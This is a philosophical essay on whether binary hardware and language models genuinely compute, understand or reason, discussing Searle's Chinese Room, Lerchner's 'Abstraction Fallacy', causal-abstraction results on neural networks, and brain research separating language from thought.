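The philosopher Oron Shagrir gives a harder example, a gate with three voltage ranges. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle range otherwise. It is an AND gate if we count the middle range as low and an OR gate if we count it as high. The gate alone doesn't determine which description is right. But if the circuits it feeds respond to the middle range as they do to the low one, the machine as a whole makes AND the right description. If they respond differently to each range, the machine has three digits, and both two-digit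 descriptions treat two of them as the same.

The notion of function is a weaker point in Piccinini's account. He explains functions as regular contributions to the goals of organisms, and for a laptop the relevant organisms are the people who make and use it. So on his account, a laptop can compute without anyone interpreting its digits, but its computing still depends on those people's goals.

Searle expected replies like these. He agreed that a stricter definition of computation might stop his wall from running WordStar, but he thought being a symbol would still depend on an observer. That may be right if a symbol has to mean something. It is much less plausible that a chip needs an observer to have distinct states that lead to one another in a regular way, because the states would still do so if everyone forgot what the chip was for.

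Horsman and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They reject the idea that everything computes, which they consider either trivially true or false, but they think computing requires a user, something that represents a physical state as an abstract one. The user doesn't have to be human or conscious. Some of them argued in earlier work that a bacterium can be its own user. In a control system, they say, the user is the equipment under control, so thermostats and the spinning governors on steam engines compute. On this view, the heating controller would be computing even if nobody ever looked at it. Saying that a boiler uses anything is a little odd, though, and they call the equipment a "proxy" for the ultimate user, who would usually be a person.

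### When the translation does the work

Researchers who look for algorithms inside neural networks face a version of the rock problem. Causal abstraction, which tests for an algorithm by swapping states between runs, depends on a translation between the network and the algorithm. In "The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they regard as reasonable, you can match any neural network to any algorithm if the translation can be as complicated as you like.

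One assumption is that different inputs put the network into different internal states, much as Putnam assumed that the rock's states were all different. A powerful enough translation can then recover the whole input from the internal state and calculate what the algorithm would have at that step. It can also work in reverse, picking an internal state that will lead to the output the algorithm requires. The network therefore passes the swapping tests even though the translation has done the algorithm's calculations.

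Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice, with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They took language models with random weights, which can't do the task, and trained translations to match the models to an algorithm that can. The match held in 100 per cent of the swaps.

Chalmers's first requirement doesn't exclude this result, because a swap already tests what would have happened otherwise. Excluding it requires a limit on the translation. Researchers usually allow only linear translations, in which each quantity in the algorithm corresponds to a weighted sum of numbers inside the network. That leaves little room for the translation to do any calculating. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and a network might store some things in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues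 conclude that there is no principled way to decide how complicated a translation may be without further assumptions about how networks store information.

We can check a translation by trying the same kind on an untrained network. If it works just as well on random weights, its success isn't evidence of what the network learned. The Othello-GPT researchers ran this check, and their probes made far more mistakes on the untrained network. We have even less reason to suspect the translation in the three-number adder from the swapping example, because we read its four wires as an ordinary binary number and couldn't adjust the reading afterwards.

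### Lerchner's mapmaker

If limits on labels and translations are enough, then half adders compute and rocks don't, and no observer has to be present. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that such limits only hide the observer. Alexander Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but wrote the paper in his own name. It attacks computational functionalism, which he describes as the view that experience comes from abstract causal structure, whatever the system is made of. His argument goes roughly like this:

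1. A physical system carries out a computation only under a mapping. If the system goes from physical state *p* to *p′*, and the mapping takes *p* to the abstract state *A* and *p′* to *A′*, then the computation goes from *A* to *A′*.
2. Physics can make a transistor settle at a stable voltage, which Lerchner calls discretization. Assigning that voltage to a fixed set of symbols, such as 0 and 1, is a separate act, which he calls alphabetization. Physics doesn't do this.
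3. Only a being that already has concepts can do it, and concepts come from experience. We get the concept of red, for example, by picking out what many experiences of red have in common. Lerchner calls such a being a mapmaker.
4. Computation therefore presupposes a conscious mapmaker, so it can't be what produces consciousness in the first place.

He concludes that a program can simulate experience but never have it, just as a graphics chip can simulate photosynthesis without making any glucose. He thinks an artificial system could be conscious, but only because of its physical makeup and how that worked, not because of its program.

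To support step 2, Lerchner imagines a device that goes through a series of voltages. Decoded with one key, the series is a melody. He says that with other keys it is the same melody backwards, or a stream of share prices, and that nothing in the voltages makes one key more correct than another.

He is right about the share prices, but often wrong about the backwards melody. "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" begins C C G G A A G. Those seven notes backwards are G A A G G C C. The device is at the same voltage for its first two steps, so any key that assigns one note to each voltage makes the first two notes the same, but the backwards version needs G and then A. We could use a key that changes from step to step, but then the structure would come from the key, as it did with the rock. So the voltages limit the structure of the series, but they don't settle what it is about. A device that also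 responds to inputs, as a computer does, would put many more limits on the key.

### Objections and replies

The paper attracted a lot of attention for a work of philosophy. According to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026), by late April it had more than 28,000 downloads and at least five other manuscripts had cited it. Not all were hostile. Nova Spivack's *Beyond the Abstraction Fallacy* accepts the paper's underlying intuition but objects that a philosophical argument isn't a formal proof, whereas Lerchner claims to have proved his conclusion logically.

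The problem with step 2 is its account of who groups the voltages. Lerchner points out that a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event that makes no difference to the computation, and he says this is because a mapmaker has declared the two voltages to be the same symbol. But the next gate in a TTL chip also responds to both voltages in the same way. People designed it to do this, but once built, it does so without their help. Lerchner could reply that this is only discretization, but then discretization already includes stable states and regular rules for what each state leads to, which is most of what a functionalist wants. The mapmaker adds only the names "0" and "1" and whatever they refer to, and functionalists don't think consciousness depends on names.

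Alex Bogdan, one of the first critics to respond, objects to step 3. Lerchner treats having a concept as something that already requires experience, which comes close to deciding the question by definition. Lerchner does discuss the rival idea that software which sorts data into clusters forms abstractions without experiencing anything. He replies that a cluster of red things is only a dense region in a space of numbers, and isn't a concept of red without an experience of red behind it. This may be true of red, but it is less obvious for prime numbers, which don't look or feel like anything in particular.

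Lerchner also says that the mapmaker is the whole organism, not a little person in the head who reads symbols. The organism never decides how to divide up the world, because its metabolism filters its surroundings into discrete states. But if an organism's physical makeup can divide things up without anyone choosing how, it is hard to see why a chip's can't. Lerchner would have to answer that the organism's divisions mean something to it because it has experiences. So his argument depends on a claim about what experience requires, although he presents it as needing only a theory of computation.

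Even if all four steps are right, they don't show that no computer is conscious. Campero and colleagues warn against confusing objections to computational functionalism with objections to conscious digital machines. A person can reject computational functionalism and still think that some digital hardware could be conscious for reasons other than its program, since a running chip is also a physical object. Lerchner may be right that there is no reason to think a chip has experiences because of the algorithm it runs, but that doesn't prove it has none.

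Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, are much more sympathetic. They trace Lerchner's main ideas to earlier writers, including Alfred Korzybski, who wrote in 1933 that the map is not the territory, and Searle, who remarked that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. They also try to rule out Piccinini's way of avoiding Lerchner's conclusion. They argue that if two different machines can carry out the same computation, the computation isn't identical to either machine. It must be an abstract type that both belong to, and somebody has to decide which machines belong.

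The first part is right, but the last part doesn't follow. Squareness is also an abstract type, and both wooden and steel pegs can have it. A square peg that is too big for a round hole won't go through, even if nobody has ever classified it. Two pegs can have the same shape without an observer to say so.

Bishop and Nasuto also distinguish signals from symbols, following the philosopher Ernst Cassirer. A signal, such as 5 volts in a circuit, belongs to the physical world and has effects there, while a symbol has a meaning. They say that AND, OR and NOT can combine digital signals without taking them outside the physical world. If so, the binary operations are in a sense in the machine and only the meaning is missing, which is a larger concession than Bishop and Nasuto seem to intend.

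### From consciousness to reason and agency

Lerchner's main conclusion is about consciousness, but he also makes claims about thinking and agency. He says that thinking is combining concepts made from experience, and that AI follows the rules for combining them without having the concepts. He also distinguishes a machine's simulated agency from a real subject's agency. Both claims depend on step 3. If a system could draw conclusions from grounds while feeling nothing, the argument gives no reason to think that a computer couldn't do it.

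Simulated photosynthesis makes no glucose, because glucose is a substance and the program only calculates how much of it there would be. But simulating a half adder in software produces the actual sum of the two digits. The photosynthesis example doesn't show whether reasoning is like photosynthesis or like addition in this respect.

Lerchner concedes that sensors and motors can solve what he calls the referential part of the problem of meaning, because they connect a robot's internal symbols to things in the world. So even on his view, the temperature reading in the heating controller could refer to the room, since a thermometer connects the two. But he denies that this connection gives the robot any experience of those things. He also treats highly capable artificial general intelligence as a real prospect, though he says it would be a very sophisticated tool without feelings.

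Bishop and Nasuto argue separately that a real agent must have something at stake in its own continued existence, as an animal does because it has to keep itself alive. Nasuto and colleagues built a robot controlled by a network of living rat neurons. Bishop and Nasuto say it showed no sign of independent agency because the neurons were no longer part of a body that maintained itself. One small culture of neurons is weak evidence for a general claim. But if they are right about this robot, being binary isn't what stops a machine from being an agent, since a robot controlled by living neurons wasn't one either.

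### Two ways to take the first premise

Anyone who uses the argument from binary operations has to decide whether its first premise describes the machine or how people interpret it. If the bits depend on an observer, "it's nothing but zeros and ones" describes the interpretation. The machine itself is electric charge moving through silicon, and calling some of that charge "1" doesn't limit what the whole machine can do. A critic could say "nothing but moving charge" instead, but that version still needs the Composition premise or the Redundancy premise.

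Searle's position gives the critic a better argument. If even the bits are our interpretation, then a program can't be what gives a machine a mind, and any reasoning we find in the machine might be our interpretation too. The conclusion about programs follows if having a mind can't depend on an observer, but the one about reasoning doesn't, because the machine might still reason thanks to its physical organisation, whatever we call its states. Searle allowed that a machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. To rule this out for computers, he would need to say which powers matter and show that chips lack them.

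The best reason to think the bits are real is that many slightly different voltages have the same effect on the next gate, and someone who knows the bits can predict what the chip will do, even with inputs it has never received. But stored numbers, machine instructions and Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board can pass the same kind of tests. A critic who accepts that the bits are real but rejects everything at higher levels has to explain what makes the bits different.

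The one real difference is that chip makers guarantee the voltage limits of every gate, whereas the match between a trained network and an algorithm is usually approximate. Sutter and colleagues showed that even a perfect match can come entirely from the translation. So some higher-level descriptions of a computer will be no better than the labels on the rock. We can't work out which ones from the fact that the machine is binary, so we have to test each one.

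## Three senses in which AI might be nothing but language

Engineers call the bit patterns that drive a processor "machine language", and the best-known AI systems are language models. So people sometimes say that AI is nothing but language, and conclude that it only describes or imitates thinking. The slogan runs together three claims:

- AI is code, and code is a language.
- AI learned everything it knows from language.
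- AI does only what language does, and language isn't thought.

Each needs its own evidence, and a person could accept any one of them and reject the others.

### What an instruction does

The MOS 6502, the chip in the Donkey Kong experiment, has an instruction made of these two bytes, or groups of eight bits:

```
01101001  00000011
```

The first byte is the opcode, which selects an operation, in this case addition. The second is the number to add, three. Suppose the accumulator, where the chip keeps its results, holds 2, and no carry is left over from an earlier sum. Slightly simplified, the chip then does this:

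1. It reads the opcode from memory.
2. The opcode's eight bits go into a block of gates called the decoder, which switches on certain control wires. For this pattern, the wires connect the accumulator and the next byte to the adder.
3. The chip reads the next byte, 00000011, and the adder puts out 00000101, which is 5.
4. The 5 replaces the 2 in the accumulator, and the chip reads the next opcode.

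If you change the first bit of the opcode from 0 to 1, the chip subtracts instead of adding. The pattern 01101001 makes the chip add only when the chip reads it as an opcode. In the standard code for text, the same byte is a lowercase "i", and as a plain number it is 105.

This instruction's opcode opens some paths through the chip and closes others, but the chip does not learn what anyone wants. It is natural to say that the instruction tells the chip to add, because programmers write it as "ADC #3", where "ADC" is short for "add with carry". But someone who hears "add three" in English has to know what three is and work out what to add it to. She can also ask why, refuse, or report the request to somebody else. English can also describe last year's weather or ask a question, and no 6502 opcode does either.

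In *When Technology Became Language*, Nofre, Priestley and Alberts ask how it came to seem natural to think of programming as a linguistic activity, and trace this to a shift in the metaphorical use of "language" in the United States in the mid-1950s. Python and C are better described as languages than machine code is, because programmers also read them to learn what a colleague's program does, though the processor does not read Python this way.

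### What compiled code is about

In the 1970s, some psychologists and AI researchers hoped that computers could show how words get their meanings. In their theory, procedural semantics, understanding a sentence is like compiling a program. The listener translates the sentence into a procedure, and that procedure is the sentence's meaning.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked this idea in *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978). He argued that compiled code, taken literally, is about registers (the chip's small stores for numbers) and memory addresses, not the world. In the heating controller, the question "Is the room above 20 degrees?" might become instructions to copy the byte at address 512 into a register, compare it with 20, and jump to another part of the program if the byte is larger. None of these instructions refers to a room. If an engineer connected address 512 to a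 fuel gauge, the same instructions would check whether a tank held more than 20 litres. So compiling the question doesn't explain how the word "room" comes to be about rooms.

Fodor's own example, taken from the philosopher Georges Rey, is a pair of programs, one that simulates the Six Day War and one that plays chess. Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, quotes his claim that "the internal career of a machine running one program would be identical" to that of a machine running the other. Rapaport also discusses a smaller example, from the philosopher Michael Rescorla, that is easier to check. A program finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by taking remainders. Given 115 and 20, it divides 115 by 20 and gets a remainder of 15, divides 20 by 15 and gets 5, and divides 15 by 5 and gets 0, so it prints 5. But if its users write their numbers in base 13,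 "115" means 1 × 169 + 1 × 13 + 5, or 187, and "20" means 26. The greatest common divisor of 187 and 26 is 1, so a machine that goes through the same steps and prints 5 now gives the wrong answer, although nothing inside it is different.

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, who had helped to develop procedural semantics, published a reply to Fodor the same year. Dennett (1991) reports in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* that Johnson-Laird accused Fodor of attacking a straw man, and Dennett thinks he showed this successfully. Some defenders of procedural semantics did mean more than moving bytes between addresses. The philosopher Patrick Suppes wrote in *Procedural Semantics* that the meaning of "red", for him, is the procedure he uses in a given context for applying the word. Applying "red" usually involves looking at something, so the procedure extends beyond memory. A defender can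 likewise count the thermometer as part of the controller's procedure for checking the room. Replacing the thermometer with a fuel gauge would then change the procedure, even if the code stayed the same.

This is a good reply, but anyone who gives it concedes Fodor's point about the code, because the thermometer now provides the connection to the room. Defenders also have to say how good the connection must be. Rapaport remembers a demonstration in which a robot failed to pick up a block that was out of place, while its program carried on "perfectly". The program had no feedback from the world and treated every action as successful.

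Dennett's quotations show that Fodor held that to have a belief is to stand in a computational relation to an internal representation. But Dennett says that the 1978 paper attacked AI in general as well as procedural semantics, and that Fodor later argued that no form of AI could succeed. The later argument was that the way people settle on beliefs can't be divided into parts that a science could study separately, and it doesn't depend on what compiled code is about. Even if Fodor was right about compiled code, "AI is code" doesn't show that a machine running the code can't reason. It also describes a language model poorly, since nobody wrote the weights.

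### Learning from language alone

The claim that AI learned only from language was close to true of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and trained on text with some code mixed in. It is no longer true of the leading commercial systems. Google introduced Gemini in December 2023 as a model trained on text, images, audio and video together, and OpenAI's GPT-4o combined text, images and audio in May 2024. By 2026 such training was normal, although some capable models still learned from text and code alone.

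A common way to feed a picture to such a model is to cut it into small squares. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 by 16, gives 14 × 14 = 196 squares. The system converts the colours in each square into a list of numbers of the same length as the list for a word, and the network processes both kinds of list together. If the squares count as language because they are tokens, then so does any other data in pieces, including the signals from the eye to the brain, and being "nothing but language" is no longer special to AI.

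Newer models also learn from results. Typically, the model writes a program, a computer runs it against tests, and training makes whatever led to a pass more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had trained a model, R1-Zero, this way on mathematics and programming, without showing it sample solutions at that stage. Its average score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Whether a program passes its tests depends on what the program does, not on what anyone has written about it, so the results provide information that text alone doesn't. However, R1-Zero started from a model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, presumably including many worked solutions. Results of this kind also cover only a small part of the world, which includes tasks such as sorting lists but not things like the smell of coffee.

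Some researchers think a model trained only on text could still learn a great deal about the world, because the world's structure shows up in what people write. Suppose different texts mention that the straight-line distance from town A to town B is 3 kilometres, from B to C is 4, and from A to C is 5. Since 3² + 4² = 5², a reader who has never seen a map can work out that the towns form a right-angled triangle, with the right angle at B. With enough towns and distances, the reader could draw a whole map. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found something like this in "Language Models Represent Space and Time" (2023). They used simple probes to read the approximate latitude and longitude of real places from the internal activity of Llama 2 models. As with Othello-GPT, this doesn't show that the model uses the information.

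The map could still be upside down or a mirror image of the real one, and the reader can't tell from the distances which actual towns A, B and C are. More text, such as "C is north of A", can narrow this down, but only for a reader who can connect "north" to something outside the text.

Other writers think that text carries only the structure of text. Barenholtz, in *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, imagines that archaeologists find clay tablets in an unknown script, and that someone produces an algorithm that predicts the right-hand side of each tablet from the left. We still wouldn't know what the tablets meant. Barenholtz thinks a language model is in much the same situation. It represents the position of "red" relative to "orange", "blood" and "firetruck", but has never encountered the color. He thinks human language works in the same way, so his argument doesn't apply only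 to machines.

Phillip Hart objects in a comment on the essay that language has this structure only because people built it while referring to things around them. The tablets can illustrate the same point. If they were grain accounts, the right-hand side might be predictable because it totals the numbers on the left. An algorithm that predicted the totals for new tablets would have to add, or do something equivalent, even if it had no access to grain. The text and its subject would then share some structure.

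In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues for a more moderate view. On Ruyant's preferred account, norms of proper use determine what a model represents. A map of Lisbon represents Lisbon, even if somebody tries to navigate Brussels with it. The makers of language models remove duplicate passages, exclude texts containing blacklisted words, and favour texts that resemble trusted sources such as Wikipedia. Later they train the model towards answers that people rate highly. Ruyant concludes that a language model directly represents a class of "appropriate" texts rather than the world.

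That seems a fair description of what the makers built the model to do, but it doesn't settle what the model's internal states track. Othello-GPT learned only from lists of moves, yet it came to track the board. Millière and Buckner report an argument, which Millière helped to develop, that later training can give a model's internal states the function of representing the world, because that training favours factually accurate answers. On that argument, pictures and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. So training on images and sound makes "it learned only from language" false, but it doesn't end the dispute, since a picture also reaches the network as a list of numbers. The dispute matters more for colours, where a system trained only on text is at an obvious disadvantage, than for arithmetic, where the disadvantage is much smaller.

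### Language and thought in the brain

The remaining claim has the most evidence behind it. In "Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought" (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson review research on whether people need language to think.

Part of the evidence comes from brain scans that measure blood flow. Researchers find each person's language areas, mostly in the left side of the brain, by comparing activity when the person reads sentences with activity when they read strings of made-up words. Then they give the same person other tasks, such as sums, logic problems or puzzles about what somebody else believes. The language areas respond little or not at all to these tasks, which depend on other areas.

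Studies of people with damage to the language areas can show whether a person could do the sums without those areas, which a scan can't. A stroke can cause aphasia, a loss of the ability to produce or understand language. Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with severe aphasia in "Agrammatic but numerate" (2005). The men had great trouble with sentences in which word order shows who did what to whom, such as "the man killed the lion". But they could still do arithmetic in which order and brackets matter, such as 12 − (5 − 2). Other people with severe aphasia can play chess and work out causes and effects. Some people with intellectual disabilities use language fluently but reason poorly. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for thought.

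Most people with aphasia had used language for decades before their strokes, so their cases don't show that anyone could have learned arithmetic without it. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that language is very important for passing on knowledge, but they claim that thinking doesn't take place in the brain's language areas.

One of these experiments also bears on whether code is a language. Anna Ivanova and colleagues scanned people's brains as they read short programs, some in Python ("Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions", 2020). The language areas responded weakly or not at all to the code, while areas used for mathematics, logic and other demanding problems responded strongly. So even for people, working out what a program does is more like solving a problem than reading prose.

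### Formal and functional competence

Kyle Mahowald, Ivanova, Fedorenko and others applied these findings to AI in "Dissociating language and thought in large language models" (2024). They distinguish formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. Formal competence is enough to know that the sentence "Ann put three apples in an empty bag and took one out, so the bag now holds ..." can grammatically continue with "two" or "seven" but not "slowly". Choosing "two" takes functional competence, which draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

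They found that the models of the time had surprisingly good formal competence. The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued in 1957 that a statistical model would treat "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order as equally remote from English. Millière and Buckner describe later work in which models trained only on sentences whose subject and verb are adjacent could still make the two agree when many words came between them. But on some artificial tests, ordinary transformers failed almost completely when phrases were nested more deeply than in their training data, although later work attributed part of the failure to how the tests represented the sentences.

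Functional competence was a different matter. Mahowald and colleagues called it spotty, and said that it often required special training or outside tools.

That verdict no longer holds for mathematics and programming. Millière and Buckner explain that the most advanced models get extra training to write out intermediate steps before answering, and that they consistently do better on reasoning tasks than ordinary language models. In July 2025 an advanced version of Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs. But Millière and Buckner note that models able to solve advanced mathematical problems can still fail on altered versions of trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers.

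These improvements don't refute Mahowald and colleagues, because companies made them largely by adding special training and tools, which the paper said models often needed. The paper also suggested that a model might need separate mechanisms for formal and functional competence to use language as people do. In "The LLM Language Network" (2025), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for such mechanisms in 18 language models. They identified the units that respond most to language by comparing the models' activity on sentences and on strings of made-up words, as researchers do with people in a scanner. Switching those units off badly damaged performance on language tasks, but switching off the same number of random units didn't. The same approach found units specialised for reasoning in some models but not in others. So these networks have some division of labour, though it may differ from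 the brain's.

### Fluency as evidence

The brain research is an argument against machine reasoning only if a language model corresponds to the brain's language areas and nothing else. People may assume this because of the name, which comes from the task the model was first trained on. Predicting the next word of the sentence about Ann's apples, with new numbers each time, takes subtraction, so training can favour whatever helps with that, even if it isn't linguistic. We can't learn from findings about stroke patients whether a particular model subtracts or recalls a memorised sentence.

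The brain research does undermine a common inference from fluency to thought. When a stranger speaks well, we reasonably assume she can also think, because in most people the two abilities go together. If they depend on different parts of the brain, a machine could have one without the other, and eloquent answers are weak evidence that it reasons. Mahowald and colleagues warn against this inference, and against concluding that a model is bad at language because it is bad at thinking.

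The research also poses a problem for people who say that AI does only what language does. If language isn't sufficient for thought, a system with nothing but language should fail at problems that require thought. When a model solves a new problem of that kind, critics have to say either that the problem didn't require thought or that the model has more than language. The first answer is sometimes right, because problems often have shortcuts. But critics have to show this for the particular problem, by changing its wording or numbers and by looking at how the model reached its answer.

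## Whether following formal rules can amount to understanding

A critic can accept that a language model solves new problems and still say that its symbols mean nothing to it. The model would be like someone who correctly fills in paperwork in a language she can't read. If the Syntax premise is true, every computer is in this position, because computers handle symbols only by their form. The best-known argument for this premise is Searle's, which doesn't depend on his claim that computation is relative to an observer.

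### Searle's argument

The argument has four premises in *Can Computers Think?* (Searle, 1984). Three of them lead to his main conclusion:

1. A computer program consists entirely of formal rules.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts, beliefs and desires are about things.
3. Form is not enough for content.
4. So no program is enough, by itself, to give a system a mind.

"Formal" means the rules pick out a symbol by its shape, not by what it stands for. For example, a rule might be that if the machine is in state 5 and reads a 1, it writes a 0 and goes to state 8. You can follow this rule without knowing whether the 1 stands for a number, a letter or a shade of grey. Searle says that the zeros and ones in a computer don't even stand for numbers. By contrast, a thought about Kansas City is about that city, whatever form the thought takes in the brain.

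He regards (1) as true by definition, (2) as an obvious fact and (3) as a truth about the concepts involved. (3) is essentially the Syntax premise. Many people don't find it obvious, so his argument depends heavily on the thought experiment he uses to support it.

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) discussed a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If you asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program would answer no, even though the story doesn't say so. Some AI researchers claimed that these programs literally understood the stories.

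Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a set of rules in English that tell him which shapes to hand back when he receives certain other shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call some of the shapes a story, others questions, and the ones he hands back answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The people outside also send him questions in English, which he answers equally well. He understands the English questions but not a word of the Chinese ones. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program that answers questions about stories, so he concludes that running the program doesn't give the computer any understanding either.

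Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands English better than French, and French better than German. But he claims that in the Chinese case he understands nothing at all.

Before Searle, Turing had already described a person standing in for a computer when he wrote in 1948 about a chess program that could be carried out by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that this person wouldn't need to know the symbols had anything to do with chess. Searle's room is also close to the version of the paper test in which someone works out each sheet from the previous one, and Searle asks what that person would understand.

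### Why better technology wouldn't help

Searle says his argument doesn't depend on the state of technology. A faster computer, a longer program or a thousand processors working at once would still be following formal rules. If following formal rules isn't enough for meaning, following more of them isn't either, just as a thicker rule book wouldn't teach him Chinese. He wouldn't have to count a very capable language model as a counterexample, because he already assumes that the room's answers are perfect.

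The argument is about what a program does by itself, so technical progress can't refute it, but this also limits what it can prove. Even if a program alone isn't enough for understanding, a machine that runs one might understand something because of its connections to the world or its physical makeup. In the same way, many people who weigh 70 kilograms understand Chinese, though not because of their weight. Searle can't object to this in general, since he thinks that brains also run any number of programs, and brains understand. To get from (4) to the conclusion that no computer understands anything, he has to show that computers have nothing besides their programs that could make them understand.

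### The system, the robot and the simulated brain

According to the systems reply, the person in the room is only one part of a larger system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system, including the rule book and the notes, understands Chinese. Its defenders agree that Searle understands no Chinese in the room but deny that this supports (3).

Searle answers that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means. So he concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either.

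This assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no part of him does. The philosopher Jack Copeland objects that parts of our brains may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball even if we can't, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Another philosopher, David Cole, argues that the answers in Chinese wouldn't be Searle's. If someone asked "What did you have for breakfast?" in Chinese, the answer would depend on the program and its data, not on what Searle ate. Cole and Ned Block compare this to two people in one head, only one of whom understands Chinese.

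Searle replies that anyone who says this is just assuming that the Chinese half understands. He adds that if having inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too, because digestion can be described as information processing. The stomach is a poor comparison, because nothing it does can sensibly be described as answering new questions about restaurants. But he is right that the systems reply doesn't prove that the system understands.

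Both sides rely on intuitions about a person who couldn't exist in practice. Working out a single token of a large language model's output gate by gate would take a person millions of years, and it's hard to be confident about what would or wouldn't be going on in a mind that could hold the whole computation.

Defenders of the robot reply propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols are connected to the things they stand for. They accept (3). They also accept (4), as Searle points out, because their reply relies on something besides the program. They reject only the step from (4) to the claim that no computer could understand.

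Searle imagines himself inside the robot's skull. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this. When the robot picks up a hamburger, he receives the symbol for hamburger and still has no idea what it means. In *Can Computers Think?* he says that the robot's causal connections to the world are irrelevant unless some mind represents them.

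It is very demanding to require that a mind represent a symbol's cause before the symbol can have a meaning. People recognised food for thousands of years before anyone knew how signals got from the eye to the brain. We would also have to explain how the mind's representation of the cause got its own meaning.

The brain-simulator reply is a direct objection to (3). Suppose a program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story. If the program doesn't understand the story, why should we say that the speaker does? People who give this reply think that the right formal structure would be enough for understanding.

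Searle finds this an odd thing for an AI researcher to say, since AI was supposed to explain the mind without studying the brain. He then replaces the computer with water pipes that have one connection for every synapse in the speaker's brain. A man turns valves on and off according to the rules, and the right Chinese answers come out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy only the pattern of the firings and not the brain's power to produce mental states. But the dispute is about whether the pattern is what matters. Someone who thinks it is can say that the pipes as a whole understand, and Searle's only new argument against this is that it seems absurd.

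### The causal powers of brains

Searle thinks that brains are biological machines that cause minds, and that anything else that caused a mind would need causal powers at least equal to a brain's. He doesn't think that only living things could have these powers, and he allows that Martians with a different chemistry might have them. He compares asking what else could cause a mind to asking whether anything other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis, which we can find out only by investigating. He says that a program's only causal power is to produce its next step when a machine runs it.

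Critics often complain that Searle doesn't say which powers of the brain matter. He mentions neurons, with their axons and dendrites, and the brain's chemical and physical structure, but he doesn't identify which part produces meaning. That isn't a fatal objection, because people knew that willow bark relieved pain long before they knew why. But they could test other plants for the same effect. We can't test a chip for the power to produce meaning in the same way. Searle doesn't accept behaviour as a test, since the room in his example behaves perfectly without understanding anything.

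In a commentary published with Searle's paper, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing the cells in someone's brain, a few at a time, with chips that responded to every signal exactly as the cells had. The person would go on talking as before, but if only neurons have the right powers, at some stage she would stop meaning anything by her words. A supporter of Searle could accept this, but would then have to explain what the neurons had been doing that the chips didn't do.

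Searle allows that engineers could one day build a device with the right powers. He says only that its program alone wouldn't give it a mind. So his positive view doesn't show that the chips in today's computers lack those powers.

### What could connect a symbol to the world

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad defended Searle against the systems reply, but he also tried to say what was missing from the room. In a 1990 paper, he called the difficulty the symbol grounding problem. If you tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, every word you looked up would lead to more Chinese words, and you could go on for years without discovering that any of them means "horse".

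Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols to things through the senses and define the others in terms of these. A system that could recognise horses and stripes could be told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and might then recognise the first zebra it saw.

A connection to the world isn't enough by itself, however, because everything that happens in a machine has countless causes, and most of them aren't what its symbols are about. Millière and Buckner describe several ideas about which connections matter:

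- Causal links: a state is about whatever reliably causes it.
- Use: a state is about whatever the system's response to it is suited to.
- Selection: a state is about whatever evolution or learning preserved it for keeping track of.

One example is a frog with a neural state that is usually caused by flies but sometimes by bees. A state that represents something must be capable of misrepresenting it, and a simple causal theory doesn't allow for this. It implies that the frog's state means "fly or bee", so the state is never wrong. A theory based only on use has the same problem if everything the frog does in response counts as a proper use. Selection gives a better answer. If evolution preserved the state because it helped frogs catch flies, then it means "fly", and a bee causes a mistake. Philosophers therefore often combine selection with causation and use.

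The heating controller's temperature reading meets all of these conditions in a simple way. The room's temperature causes the reading, the reading controls the heater, and the designers included it to track the room's temperature (design here takes the place of selection). If someone puts a lamp next to the thermometer, the reading will be wrong about the room. As Fodor argued about compiled code, nothing in the program itself refers to a room. So on these theories, Searle is right that form isn't enough for content. But a machine can have more than form, including the kinds of causal links, uses and histories that give a frog's states their content.

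A defender of the Syntax premise can object that the reading means something to the people in the room but not to the controller. This objection is plausible for the controller, which is simple and whose only standard of correctness comes from its designers. It is less clearly right for a language model, because training rather than an engineer determines what the model's internal states do.

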